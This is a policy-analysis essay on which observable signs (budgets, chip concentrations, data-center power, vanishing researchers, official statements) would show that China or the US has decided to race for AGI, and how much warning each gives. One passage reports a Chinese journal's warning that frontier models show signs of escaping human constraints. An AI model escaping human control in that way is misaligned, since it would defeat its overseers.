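# Signs that a state has decided to race for AGI, and how much warning they give

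## What counts as a decision to race, and how its signs are chosen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments fund, regulate and buy from those companies. Either government could go further and make it a national goal to reach AGI as fast as possible. Other states would badly want to know about that decision, but the leaders who made it might want to hide it. Outside observers would then have to infer it from visible signs such as buildings, chip orders, budgets and the movements of scientists. Intelligence services have worked on similar problems since the 1940s, mostly trying to tell whether a foreign army was about to attack, and much of their method applies here.

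### Defining the decision

AGI has no generally accepted definition. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND research institute and the University of Pennsylvania. Most of these definitions describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

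A Chinese official who calls for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, may have AGI in mind or merely a more versatile product. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and concluded that the term is closer in meaning to "general AI". It covers broadly capable software that may fall short of human ability, equal it or exceed it.

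A race decision is a choice by a state's leadership to pursue AGI as fast as possible, putting it ahead of other uses of money, chips, power and people. The definition combines an aim with a priority, and the priority matters more to an observer because leaders can profess an aim without giving anything up. Giving AGI priority means taking resources from others, such as another ministry's budget, another customer's chips or a factory's electricity, and the people outside the project who lose them may complain. Most writing on the subject uses "race" more loosely. Kreps and colleagues do not share one meaning of the word, and their collection refers to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China.

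Several ordinary activities can look like a decision to race, and industrial policy is the most similar. It supports a whole sector for the sake of growth, exports and prestige, and it tends to spread money widely. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030 and so gain a "first mover advantage". Analysts dispute whether China is racing for AGI, and the plan can't settle the question, because a government can want to lead in AI without sacrificing much else to get there. State funding for a Chinese laboratory is even weaker evidence of a race, because Hannas and colleagues find state involvement throughout Chinese AI.

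Commercial competition can produce the same rush without anyone ordering it. Miles Brundage, in a paper for Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes companies that already cut corners on safety under pressure from their rivals. A firm that expected AGI to make money would also borrow heavily and build one data center after another. An analyst can ask whether the company would have bought these chips, and used them in this way, for its own profit if the government were not involved.

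Armed forces also buy AI software for intelligence analysis, logistics and drones, and they can spend a great deal on it without any interest in AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Defense funding for an AI laboratory is therefore weak evidence by itself that a state has decided to race for AGI.

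A state may also never make a single decision to race. Governments often form a policy in steps, with a loan guarantee one year, a priority permit the next and a secrecy rule after that. The definition applies once leaders have accepted the priority, even if no one can say exactly when they did.

### Chips, training runs and megawatts

Modern AI runs on specialized processors called accelerators or GPUs. Their computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

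A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Thousands of linked chips work through a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers little by little until its outputs improve. The run lasts weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of them per second at the precision common in training, and a large cluster in practice achieves perhaps 40 percent of that rate. So 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about

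100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A cluster one tenth the size needs 1,000 days for the same calculation. A state that hides its project by keeping it small therefore slows it down, which fits poorly with a decision to race. It can instead divide the work among several small sites, but then the links between the chips are slower and more people know about the project.

Observers can also use electricity as a measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts (MW), the average draw of some 8,000 American homes. That works out to one kilowatt per chip, which is a rule of thumb. A standard server with eight H100s is rated at about 10 kilowatts before cooling, so a real site may need a third to a half more power than the rule implies. Newer chips do more computation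 per watt, so a state limited to less efficient ones needs more power for the same result and is easier to spot. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above roughly 10 MW by their cooling equipment, but it may miss smaller ones.

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, which is called inference. From above, a data center training a model looks much like one running a model for customers. A site's size and power use indicate the most it could do, but not what its owner is using it for.

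### Three forms a race could take

The most familiar picture is a central state project with one budget and one chain of command, like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sketches how a government-led version might work, including an intelligence division that would track Chinese progress through grid data, chip smuggling and lists of important researchers. Because a central project gathers resources that used to be spread across many places, observers could expect a very large or unexplained line in the budget, a new agency with power over older ones, one or more giant sites, and well-known researchers leaving companies for a government employer. A state could hardly hide the project's size, but it might well disguise its purpose under a label such as scientific supercomputing.

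Protecting the project would also leave traces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists actions a rival might take against it, from recruiting or extorting insiders to cyberattacks on chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants, and notes that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles. A state might respond by burying its data centers deep underground. That would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars and make it prohibitively difficult to expand computing capacity tenfold later. A commercial operator would probably not accept that expense and limit on growth. A deep excavation with enough power for a city would therefore have few innocent explanations, the most obvious being a military command bunker.

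When a state quietly directs private firms, the laboratories keep their names, owners and products. A company might hold chips back for its own research while paying customers wait, a grid operator might move one data center to the head of the queue, or a profitable product line might close without explanation. Each of these has a business explanation, so they raise suspicion only when several accumulate. In the United States, lawsuits, contracts and shareholder filings would probably reveal some of the state's involvement. In China, officials are already so involved in companies that an observer would have to detect a change in their involvement.

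A case from Wuhan illustrates the difficulty. Hannas and colleagues report that in May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" in the city, where a new AI computing center began operating the same month. This partnership between a state institute, a private firm and a local government was public, and ordinary industrial policy would produce just this kind of joint platform.

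A covert project hides its existence or its purpose, while a visible civilian sector serves as cover. Its traces are mostly gaps: purchased chips that nobody can locate, electricity use that matches no known customer, and scientists who have gone quiet. Specialists in verifying AI treaties have studied this form the most, because a state that cheated on a treaty would choose it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways of checking compliance and puts those for covert projects in their own group. Koopmanschap and Barten give figures on how many chips such a project could hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Ten thousand chips, enough for a site that satellites could barely detect, are about one in every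 2,000 of the world's total.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that open-source intelligence, such as news reports and social media posts, could reveal hidden construction, but says that underwater sites, or well-hidden ones with strong operational security, would be hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and hacking to learn what goes on inside a site once it has been found, and rates this as more difficult than assessing models that their developers release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the danger from secret projects as a question for future research.

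A government could also mix the forms, for instance by running a covert site with people and chips from the firms it directs.

### Hypotheses first, then a watch list

The practice of choosing signs in advance is called indications and warning, and it has its own literature. Cynthia Grabo, who drew on 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), dates the practice to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other Cold War threats led analysts to list what a foreign state might do before it started a war. An indicator is an action on the list, and an indication is evidence that the action is happening. After North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the American agencies largely by surprise, an interagency Watch Committee began to meet weekly, and it lasted for 25 years.

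Analysts do better to start with hypotheses than with the incoming news, where they will find something alarming most weeks. They write down the possible explanations, including harmless ones, ask what each would require a state to do, and only then look for those actions.

A once-secret Cold War experiment illustrates the method. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner started with a list of 123 indicators from the National Indications Center, the American office responsible for warning of an attack by the Soviet bloc. They set up seven hypotheses, including premeditated surprise attack, limited war, and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five people with experience of warning then scored a sample of 28 indicators against every hypothesis, from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong evidence against, making 196 judgments each. Ramsey and Boerner averaged the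 scores for eight of the indicators and compared the resulting profiles.

They explained their aim with an invented example that has three indicators and three hypotheses. One indicator scores −0.5 under the first hypothesis and +1.5 under the other two. An analyst who observes it has reason to doubt the first hypothesis but has learned nothing about which of the other two is true. Similarly, in the real data, the eight indicators separated general war from limited war quite well, but limited war and guerrilla warfare had nearly the same profile. The widespread appearance of new code systems could be preparation for a surprise attack, but it could equally be several other things.

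The judges also disagreed, and some of the disagreement went away once Ramsey and Boerner found that people had understood the hypotheses differently. They rewrote each hypothesis as a formula with seven parts: the degree of surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets and any accompanying diplomacy. The experiment relied on the opinions of only five people, and nobody checked the scores against events. But its point about definitions still matters for anyone studying AGI, because "China is racing" is at least as vague as any hypothesis the judges scored.

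For AGI, the method calls for at least six hypotheses: a central project, quiet direction, a covert project, industrial policy, commercial competition and military AI. The next step is to work out what would have to happen if each were true. Grabo observes that a state preparing to attack needs to take very few political steps and can easily disguise them, but it cannot fight without moving troops and supplies. In a race for AGI, the political steps are speeches, plans and new ministries. The equivalents of troops and supplies are chips, electricity and skilled people, which every form of the race requires.

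The result is a watch list that gives, for each observable, the hypothesis it favors and where to look for it. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an essay on the CIA's website, describes an analyst who checks incoming scraps of information against such a list and keeps returning to old items that are no longer news, because a pattern can look threatening even when each piece looks innocuous. Training material for analysts from Pherson Associates (2012) requires the list to be a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the event were under way. Hardly any single sign of an AGI race would meet so demanding a standard. A looser, more workable definition counts as an indicator any observable event that is more likely if a state has decided to race than if it has not. This produces a long list of weak entries, so the analyst needs some way to sort them.

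### Four tests for an indicator

Ramsey and Boerner criticized their own experiment for ignoring how likely each indicator was to occur and to be detected. They also suggested grouping indicators by how easily the Soviet bloc could manipulate them. The four tests come from these points and from the problems of discrimination and time.

The most important criterion for choosing a sign is discrimination, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the state is racing than if it is not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Even a sign that is certain to appear during a race is worthless if it is also certain to appear without one.

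Lead time is the time from when a sign first becomes observable to the arrival of AGI. Warning time is what remains of it after people have noticed the sign, interpreted it and persuaded others. Grabo separates strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when forces are already in motion. Early signs tend to be ambiguous, so a list of only clear signs would mostly give tactical warning.

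An indicator's visibility depends on who can observe it and with what. Anyone who reads the right language can find some indicators online, while others require satellite images, and some can come only from a well-placed informant.

How easily a state can hide a sign is separate from how visible the sign normally is, though people often confuse the two. A government can stop the publication of scientific papers with a single order but cannot hide a power station that way, even though both are visible to the whole world. The test also covers faking, since a government might exaggerate its effort to impress a rival or play it down to lull one. Grabo warns that the most successful deceptions exploit what the victim already believes.

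### The CSET watchboard

Hannas and colleagues published a pilot "watchboard", an attempt to establish from public sources who in China was taking what steps toward general AI. They wanted early notice of a Chinese lead and protection against false alarms. They recall the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, an alleged Soviet advantage over the United States, and fear that hype about Chinese AI could likewise lead to a crash program and an unnecessary arms race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives a similar warning about the Manhattan Project, several of whose scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven its incautious pace.

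The team built a modest system, consisting of a database of organizations and people and a bilingual list of keywords that it expected to keep at 100 to 200 terms. Software periodically searches the internet, the database and a large collection of scholarly literature for the keywords, and passes the hits to human analysts. For a permanent operation, the team proposed 11 posts: six Chinese linguists, a database manager, a software engineer, an editor who also handles graphics, a project manager, and someone to deal with outside experts. The team says China has a cadre of 100,000 people following American technology.

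Their two case studies suggest what such a list can catch and what it can miss. An earlier worldwide survey of AGI programs had dropped Xiamen University after its best-known project ended. Searches in 2021 found a reinvigorated AI institute there, staff who spoke of AGI as a goal, and 93 papers written jointly with the internet company Tencent. The team counts this as a success, though it admits that it found no "hot" AGI program. It failed in Wuhan, where it had noticed two state research grants to scientists at a university, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when the average grant in the field was under $120,000. Grants that large are the kind of anomaly a warning system should catch, but the team excluded them from its totals as outliers. It also missed the opening of the city's computing center.

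### Six entries under the tests

The watchboard's general list has about thirty entries, which range from "expressions of intent" to a rise in the breeding of laboratory primates. The team assembled it from its reading on AI and AGI, and intended it to track progress toward general AI. A race decision is a narrower target, so some entries will suit it badly through no fault of the people who wrote them. Hannas and colleagues did not score their entries. Judged as signs of a race decision in either China or the United States, six of them come out roughly like this:

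| Entry | Discrimination | Lead time | Visibility | Ease of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased budgets | Poor | Long | Good for published budgets and company accounts | Moderate: money can move under other headings |
| Expansion of physical plant | Poor | Long, since building comes before use | Good, from satellites and permits | Hard for large sites, easier below about 10 MW |
| Concentrations of compute | Weak | Medium | Partial, through chip sales and power use | Moderate |
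| Expressions of intent | Poor | Long but uncertain | Excellent | Trivial to hide or to fake |
| "Disappearance" of researchers | Fair for one person, better for a group | Medium | Good, if someone already tracks the names | Hard to hide the absence, easy to invent a reason |
| "Black" AI programs | Strong | Unknown | Very poor | Easy, since secrecy is the point |

Budgets, plant expansion and expressions of intent are too common to distinguish a decision to race from other explanations. All of them also appear under industrial policy, under commercial competition and in many military programs. They resemble the indicator in Ramsey and Boerner's example that scored the same under two hypotheses. They have also become less informative over time. In 2022 it was still somewhat unusual for a laboratory to declare AGI as its goal, but today such declarations are standard in company announcements.

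Concentrations of compute are a slightly better sign of a decision to race. Large training runs need many chips with fast links between them, so a company with no government behind it will also build the biggest cluster it can afford. But a state with no large concentration, visible or suspected, is probably not racing, so the absence of one may be more useful to an analyst than its presence.

The disappearance of researchers from public view is a more promising sign, because a racing state has a reason to silence them, while a firm that wants to recruit has a reason to publicize them. But scientists also disappear from view when they retire, fall ill, start companies, or join an employer that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons. One disappearance is therefore weak evidence, but ten from different institutions, among people whose skills fit together, would be much harder to explain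 away.

"Black" programs are the least usable entry on the watch list, though they look like the best, because nobody observes a secret program directly. Analysts infer it from smaller observations, such as a tender with no stated purpose, a guarded building, or money that the accounts do not explain. Putting the program itself on the list skips the inference that the list is supposed to organize. An analyst would do better to list those observations and test each one separately.

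The weak entries can be improved too. Grabo attaches a condition to her strongest military sign, that the buildup has to exceed any legitimate defensive requirement. The definition of a race decision supplies a similar condition, because it requires other uses to give way. The entry for plant expansion can be narrowed to a data center whose capacity no customer, tenant or product accounts for. Concentration of compute can be narrowed to the transfer of chips away from paying users, and a bigger budget can count only when spending with strong political support shrinks to make room for it. These versions better distinguish a race from other activity, but they take far more work to check. An analyst can count new buildings from satellite images, but has to know the local market rather well before saying that one of them has no customers.

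## Government orders, budgets and leaders' statements

A government that decides to race for AGI has to instruct its ministries, fund its agencies and give someone the authority to overrule officials who would rather spend the money on something else. Part of this usually becomes public in speeches, plans, budgets and orders, sometimes before anyone has ordered chips or started construction. These official statements are therefore the signs closest to the decision itself, but they are easy to misread because governments announce much more than they carry out.

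### How officials announce a priority

Speeches may come many years before AGI, though an observer can't know how many. In China the occasion to watch is the Politburo study session, where an expert lectures the Communist Party's top leaders and the general secretary, Xi Jinping, sets out the line officials are to follow. The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. A leader can hide a decision by leaving it out of a speech. More often, speeches mislead because leaders promise too much, calling a great many technologies decisive.

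Chinese party newspapers usually explain what a major announcement meant, so analysts can check their first reading a few months later. In spring 2023, for example, the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily* contrasted it with specialized AI and described it as still in its early stages. In a staged debate published in early 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, a "Skeptic" who doubts that China is racing for AGI cites the article and concludes that the leaders meant general-purpose AI.

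Leaders' meetings with executives are also hard to interpret right away. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of the company's breakthrough in early 2025. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at Xi's meeting, and an earlier premier had courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company.

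A published plan covers several years and could give that much notice. But plans take time to draft, so a sudden decision might come too late to be included. Governments also leave things out. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 announced 16 major projects but named only 13. Ambitious wording can also spread for financial reasons. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes two Chinese competitions for uses of "general artificial intelligence" in 2023. One, in Anhui province, drew more than 300 teams, and some winners could qualify for provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars, which gave companies a reason to call their products general AI.

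Budget lines are better evidence of what a government will give up for AGI, and they usually appear months or years before the equipment they pay for is running. But governments can hide this spending. The Manhattan Project drew on the War Department's general funds, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. China can also spend through state-owned banks and companies, which keeps the spending out of ministries' accounts.

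In January 2025, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as clear evidence of commitment. The Skeptic calculates that it amounts to $28 billion a year, against an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, the data-center venture of OpenAI and its partners. The Chinese money also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and state bankers avoid speculative bets. But the bank's chairman named computing centers as a priority, so the total alone doesn't show how committed the state is to AGI.

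Other budget lines are much smaller than they first appear. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed AGI as a funding area, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described aimed for data centers with 1,024 GPUs by 2025. At one kilowatt per chip, such a site would draw about one megawatt.

A new body with power over several ministries is a stronger sign, because the ministries lose some of their independence, but it may come late. Xi likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the slogan for China's nuclear and space programs under Mao Zedong. In January 1955, Mao and his colleagues decided to build a nuclear bomb. They waited until November 1962 to set up a special committee to make the bureaucracy cooperate, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers under Premier Zhou Enlai. China tested its first bomb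 23 months later. The committee was secret, and even if a spy had reported it immediately, the warning would have come almost eight years after the decision.

Governments also create such bodies for routine reasons, such as overlapping mandates. China already has a Central Science and Technology Commission. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, has said that China will not join in "unrestrained international competition", a statement The Believer dismisses as diplomacy.

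Orders that make companies pool chips, models or staff would probably be the last of these signs to appear, perhaps a year or two before AGI, because a government has to know what it wants to build before it issues them. A private instruction or a classified contract would leave little public record, but it could still become known because rival firms dislike sharing and their employees talk.

A government can also issue a similar order to avoid waste. China's planners are building a National Unified Computing Power Network to pool computing capacity across the country and send work to idle data centers. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an expert forum from Stanford's DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains the network as an effort to get more out of scarce chips after local governments built data centers without regard to demand. The network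 would look more like part of a race if its managers began to reserve most of the capacity for one or two model developers.

### Is AGI central to Beijing's plans?

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues in detail that China is racing for AGI. He starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included general AI models and theory among its research targets. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. The city of Beijing backed a new Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

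The last major step in Johnson's account is the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which promotes AI throughout the economy and has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that the party is pursuing research breakthroughs and wide adoption at the same time. Under what the party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centers and sets standards, and companies turn the breakthroughs into products.

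Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown center behind the watchboard, support part of this case. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) find in *China's Embodied AI* that China is putting AI into robots and drones both to make money and as a path to AGI. They argue that Chinese planners recognize several routes to advanced AI, whereas American firms rely mostly on large language models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* traces the idea to Beijing scientists who proposed it in 2021, and describes a trial in Wuhan that is meant to precede a nationwide rollout. If this is right, an observer who looks only for giant language models could miss the effort.

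Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, sees China differently. In *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and integration with physical products. Export controls, which keep them from matching American firms' computing power, push them in that direction, as does state support for AI in factories, schools and hospitals. In testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. American Affairs carries a related argument, that Americans should consider whether China's emphasis on open models and practical uses is a sincere choice rather than a consolation for being behind.

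The two camps cite many of the same documents. The skeptical readings below come from ChinaTalk's Skeptic, DigiChina's forum and Chan's newsletter, High Capacity.

| Document | Read as pursuit of AGI | Read as adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | It made general AI models and theory a research target (Johnson) | It mentioned them once, in passing (High Capacity) |
| Politburo meeting, spring 2023 | Top leaders explicitly stressed developing AGI, a shift toward long-term ambitions (ChinaTalk's Believer) | The *People's Daily* explained it as general-purpose AI (ChinaTalk's Skeptic) |
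| Local AGI measures, from 2023 | Cities and provinces pooled computing power and funded new approaches (Believer, Johnson) | The small print is about health care, city management and self-driving cars (Skeptic) |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi called for winning the advantage soon after DeepSeek's success (Johnson) | Xi did not mention AGI (High Capacity) |
| "AI+" policy, August 2025 | It tied advanced models and agents to national milestones (Johnson) | It makes no direct reference to AGI (High Capacity) |
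| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | It treats AGI as separate from general-purpose models (Qian, discussed below) | It only encourages exploration, and that year's work report omits AGI (DigiChina) |

The ambiguous Chinese term explains some of the disagreement, and robots explain more of it. Chan counts a humanoid robot in a factory as adoption, while Hannas and colleagues think it may be a step toward AGI. Johnson also counts documents in which the term never appears. He argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI without naming it, and that adoption funds and legitimizes the research. On that theory, almost any Chinese policy that favors AI supports his conclusion. Skeptics can likewise attribute each mention of AGI to translation or fashion. Neither side's reading is worth much as a warning unless it specifies what would prove it wrong. ChinaTalk does specify this,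 saying it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralizing resources and changed their tone at the same time.

Johnson could be right that China wants AGI even if it hasn't decided to race for it. A decision to race means taking money, chips and people away from other uses, and Johnson insists that research and adoption don't compete for priority in Beijing. His evidence is consistent with a government that wants AGI alongside its other goals. A document that showed a decision to race would have to name something China was giving up.

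Jacob Stokes takes a middle position in *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He considers four ways of interpreting China's behavior and finds that a messy, still-developing mix of all four describes it best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

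A mixed finding is harder to use than either simple answer because an observer has to track how the proportions change. A false alarm would be dangerous if officials had plans ready to stop China from developing AGI. The CNAS report recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to do this, and that it build a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI.

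### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in the DigiChina forum. One brief passage covers AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It encourages work on several kinds of AI and exploring pathways toward AGI, and the next sentence promotes general-purpose large models and models for particular industries.

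Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, takes the separate mention of general-purpose models as a sign that the first term must now mean AGI. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, translates the same words as "general-purpose AI". Qian's reading seems better, since the drafters had little reason to name the same thing twice in two sentences. Even so, "explore" is about the weakest verb they could have used. AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, as Qian points out, or in the government's 2026 work report, which sets out officials' tasks for the year. Costigan infers that the leaders see AGI as a later goal.

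Qian shows that the plan's list of promising technologies closely follows what prominent Chinese scientists had been saying about how to reach AGI. One scientist with such views, Zheng Nanning, lectured at the Politburo's session in April 2025. The passage may therefore be a success for researchers seeking funding and permission for their work. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in the idea but don't organize policy around it.

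The plan makes firmer commitments on markets, including government purchases of computing services and more state buying of Chinese technology. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in public tenders, and that energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers with Chinese AI chips. These measures reward companies for using domestic chips even when foreign ones are better. They suggest that planners currently put independence ahead of speed, although a government that expected a long race under export controls might do the same.

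Official wording can also understate work relevant to AGI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published a paper on a system that found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories would call this progress toward AI that improves itself, which many of them see as the route to AGI. Neither Chinese organization used that language, as Qian notes, so a search for "AGI" in official documents would have missed both. The Shanghai laboratory presented its work as part of the state's adoption policy.

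### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, under the name Qing Yuan (Qing, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. It also attacks unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. It proposes that cooperation begin with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, but does not propose slowing AI development.

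*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may mistake the essay for the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". Still, the passage was deliberate. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the journal's website 11 days later, kept it but dropped the criticism of export controls.

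The tone was new. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that as recently as September, China had rejected American talk of AI wiping out humanity as "fearmongering". In April the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had listed six kinds of threat to China in the same journal, including the technology contest between great powers (Trivium China, 2026).

ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that nobody worries about extinction from AGI without believing that AGI is possible. The essay does weaken the Skeptic's claim that Chinese officials don't take the idea seriously, but it is much poorer evidence about whether China is racing. A leadership that feared losing control of AI might seek an agreement with Washington or hurry to get there first, and it could publish this essay in either case. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July has the same weakness.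 He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which can be quoted in support of either speed or restraint. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) explains the comparison at length, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control.

### The same questions in Washington

The most explicit official proposal for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the U.S. Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give goods for the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the military's supply system, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders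 before all others. If enacted, this would come close to meeting the definition of a race decision, because other customers would have to wait. But the commission's recommendations did not bind the government.

Americans who stand to gain from the idea of a race also promote it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race powerful but misleading, and reproduces part of a letter that OpenAI sent to the White House science office. The letter linked competition with China to the company's requests for help with infrastructure, relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea reached the Biden administration through think tanks and advisers. An official who talks about a race may therefore be describing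 a policy or repeating what a lobbyist said.

The stated purpose of President Trump's Genesis Mission, set up by executive order in November 2025, is faster science, and the order doesn't set AGI as a target. It sounds like a race because the order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order also sets deadlines, which make it more than a slogan. It requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that connects federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models, and to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, if Congress provides the money.

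The executive order of June 2026 was about oversight. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Early access could help officials find dangerous abilities in a model or use those abilities before anyone else, but a government could want either without having decided to build AGI faster.

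Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Announcing a task force commits a government to little beyond meetings and a report, even when the name suggests a crash program. The force would become a serious sign of a race if its head could move money, chips or staff between departments.

The name is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on September 29 requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, and giving regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. A Chinese analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would see a surge, even though the programs themselves had not changed.

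Trump's statements also leave it unclear whether the United States has decided to race. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26 he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not combine its efforts with China's. On November 20, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Both remarks could be sincere. Refusing to slow private companies down is a different policy from ordering the state to speed them up, and only the second would count as a decision to race.

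Chinese writers interpret American documents as freely as Americans interpret Chinese ones. An essay in China-US Focus finds a strategy for leadership in AGI in American orders going back to 2019, although the title of that year's order refers only to artificial intelligence. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou (2026) sees Washington increasing its control over AI firms, citing the $500 billion Stargate venture and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's efforts to have leading companies discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Zhou also reads the Pentagon's listing of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a sign of deep disagreement inside the government over who should control AI. A state that had decided to race would have a strong reason to settle that disagreement.

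### Which statements cost enough to count

The political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a statement believable. It can sink costs, by spending money it won't get back, or tie its hands, by making a promise that would be embarrassing or damaging to break. Fearon was writing about governments that want foreigners to believe them. A government racing for AGI may want foreigners not to believe it is racing, so an observer has to look for spending and hard-to-break promises at home, whether or not the government means anyone abroad to notice them.

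To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten governments in a race would mention AGI in a national plan, and that seven in ten governments outside one would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so a mention is very weak evidence of a race. Now suppose that half of racing governments would openly cut another favored program to pay for AGI, but only one in 20 of the others would. That ratio is 10, so such a cut is much stronger evidence, though its absence proves little because half of racing governments wouldn't make one.

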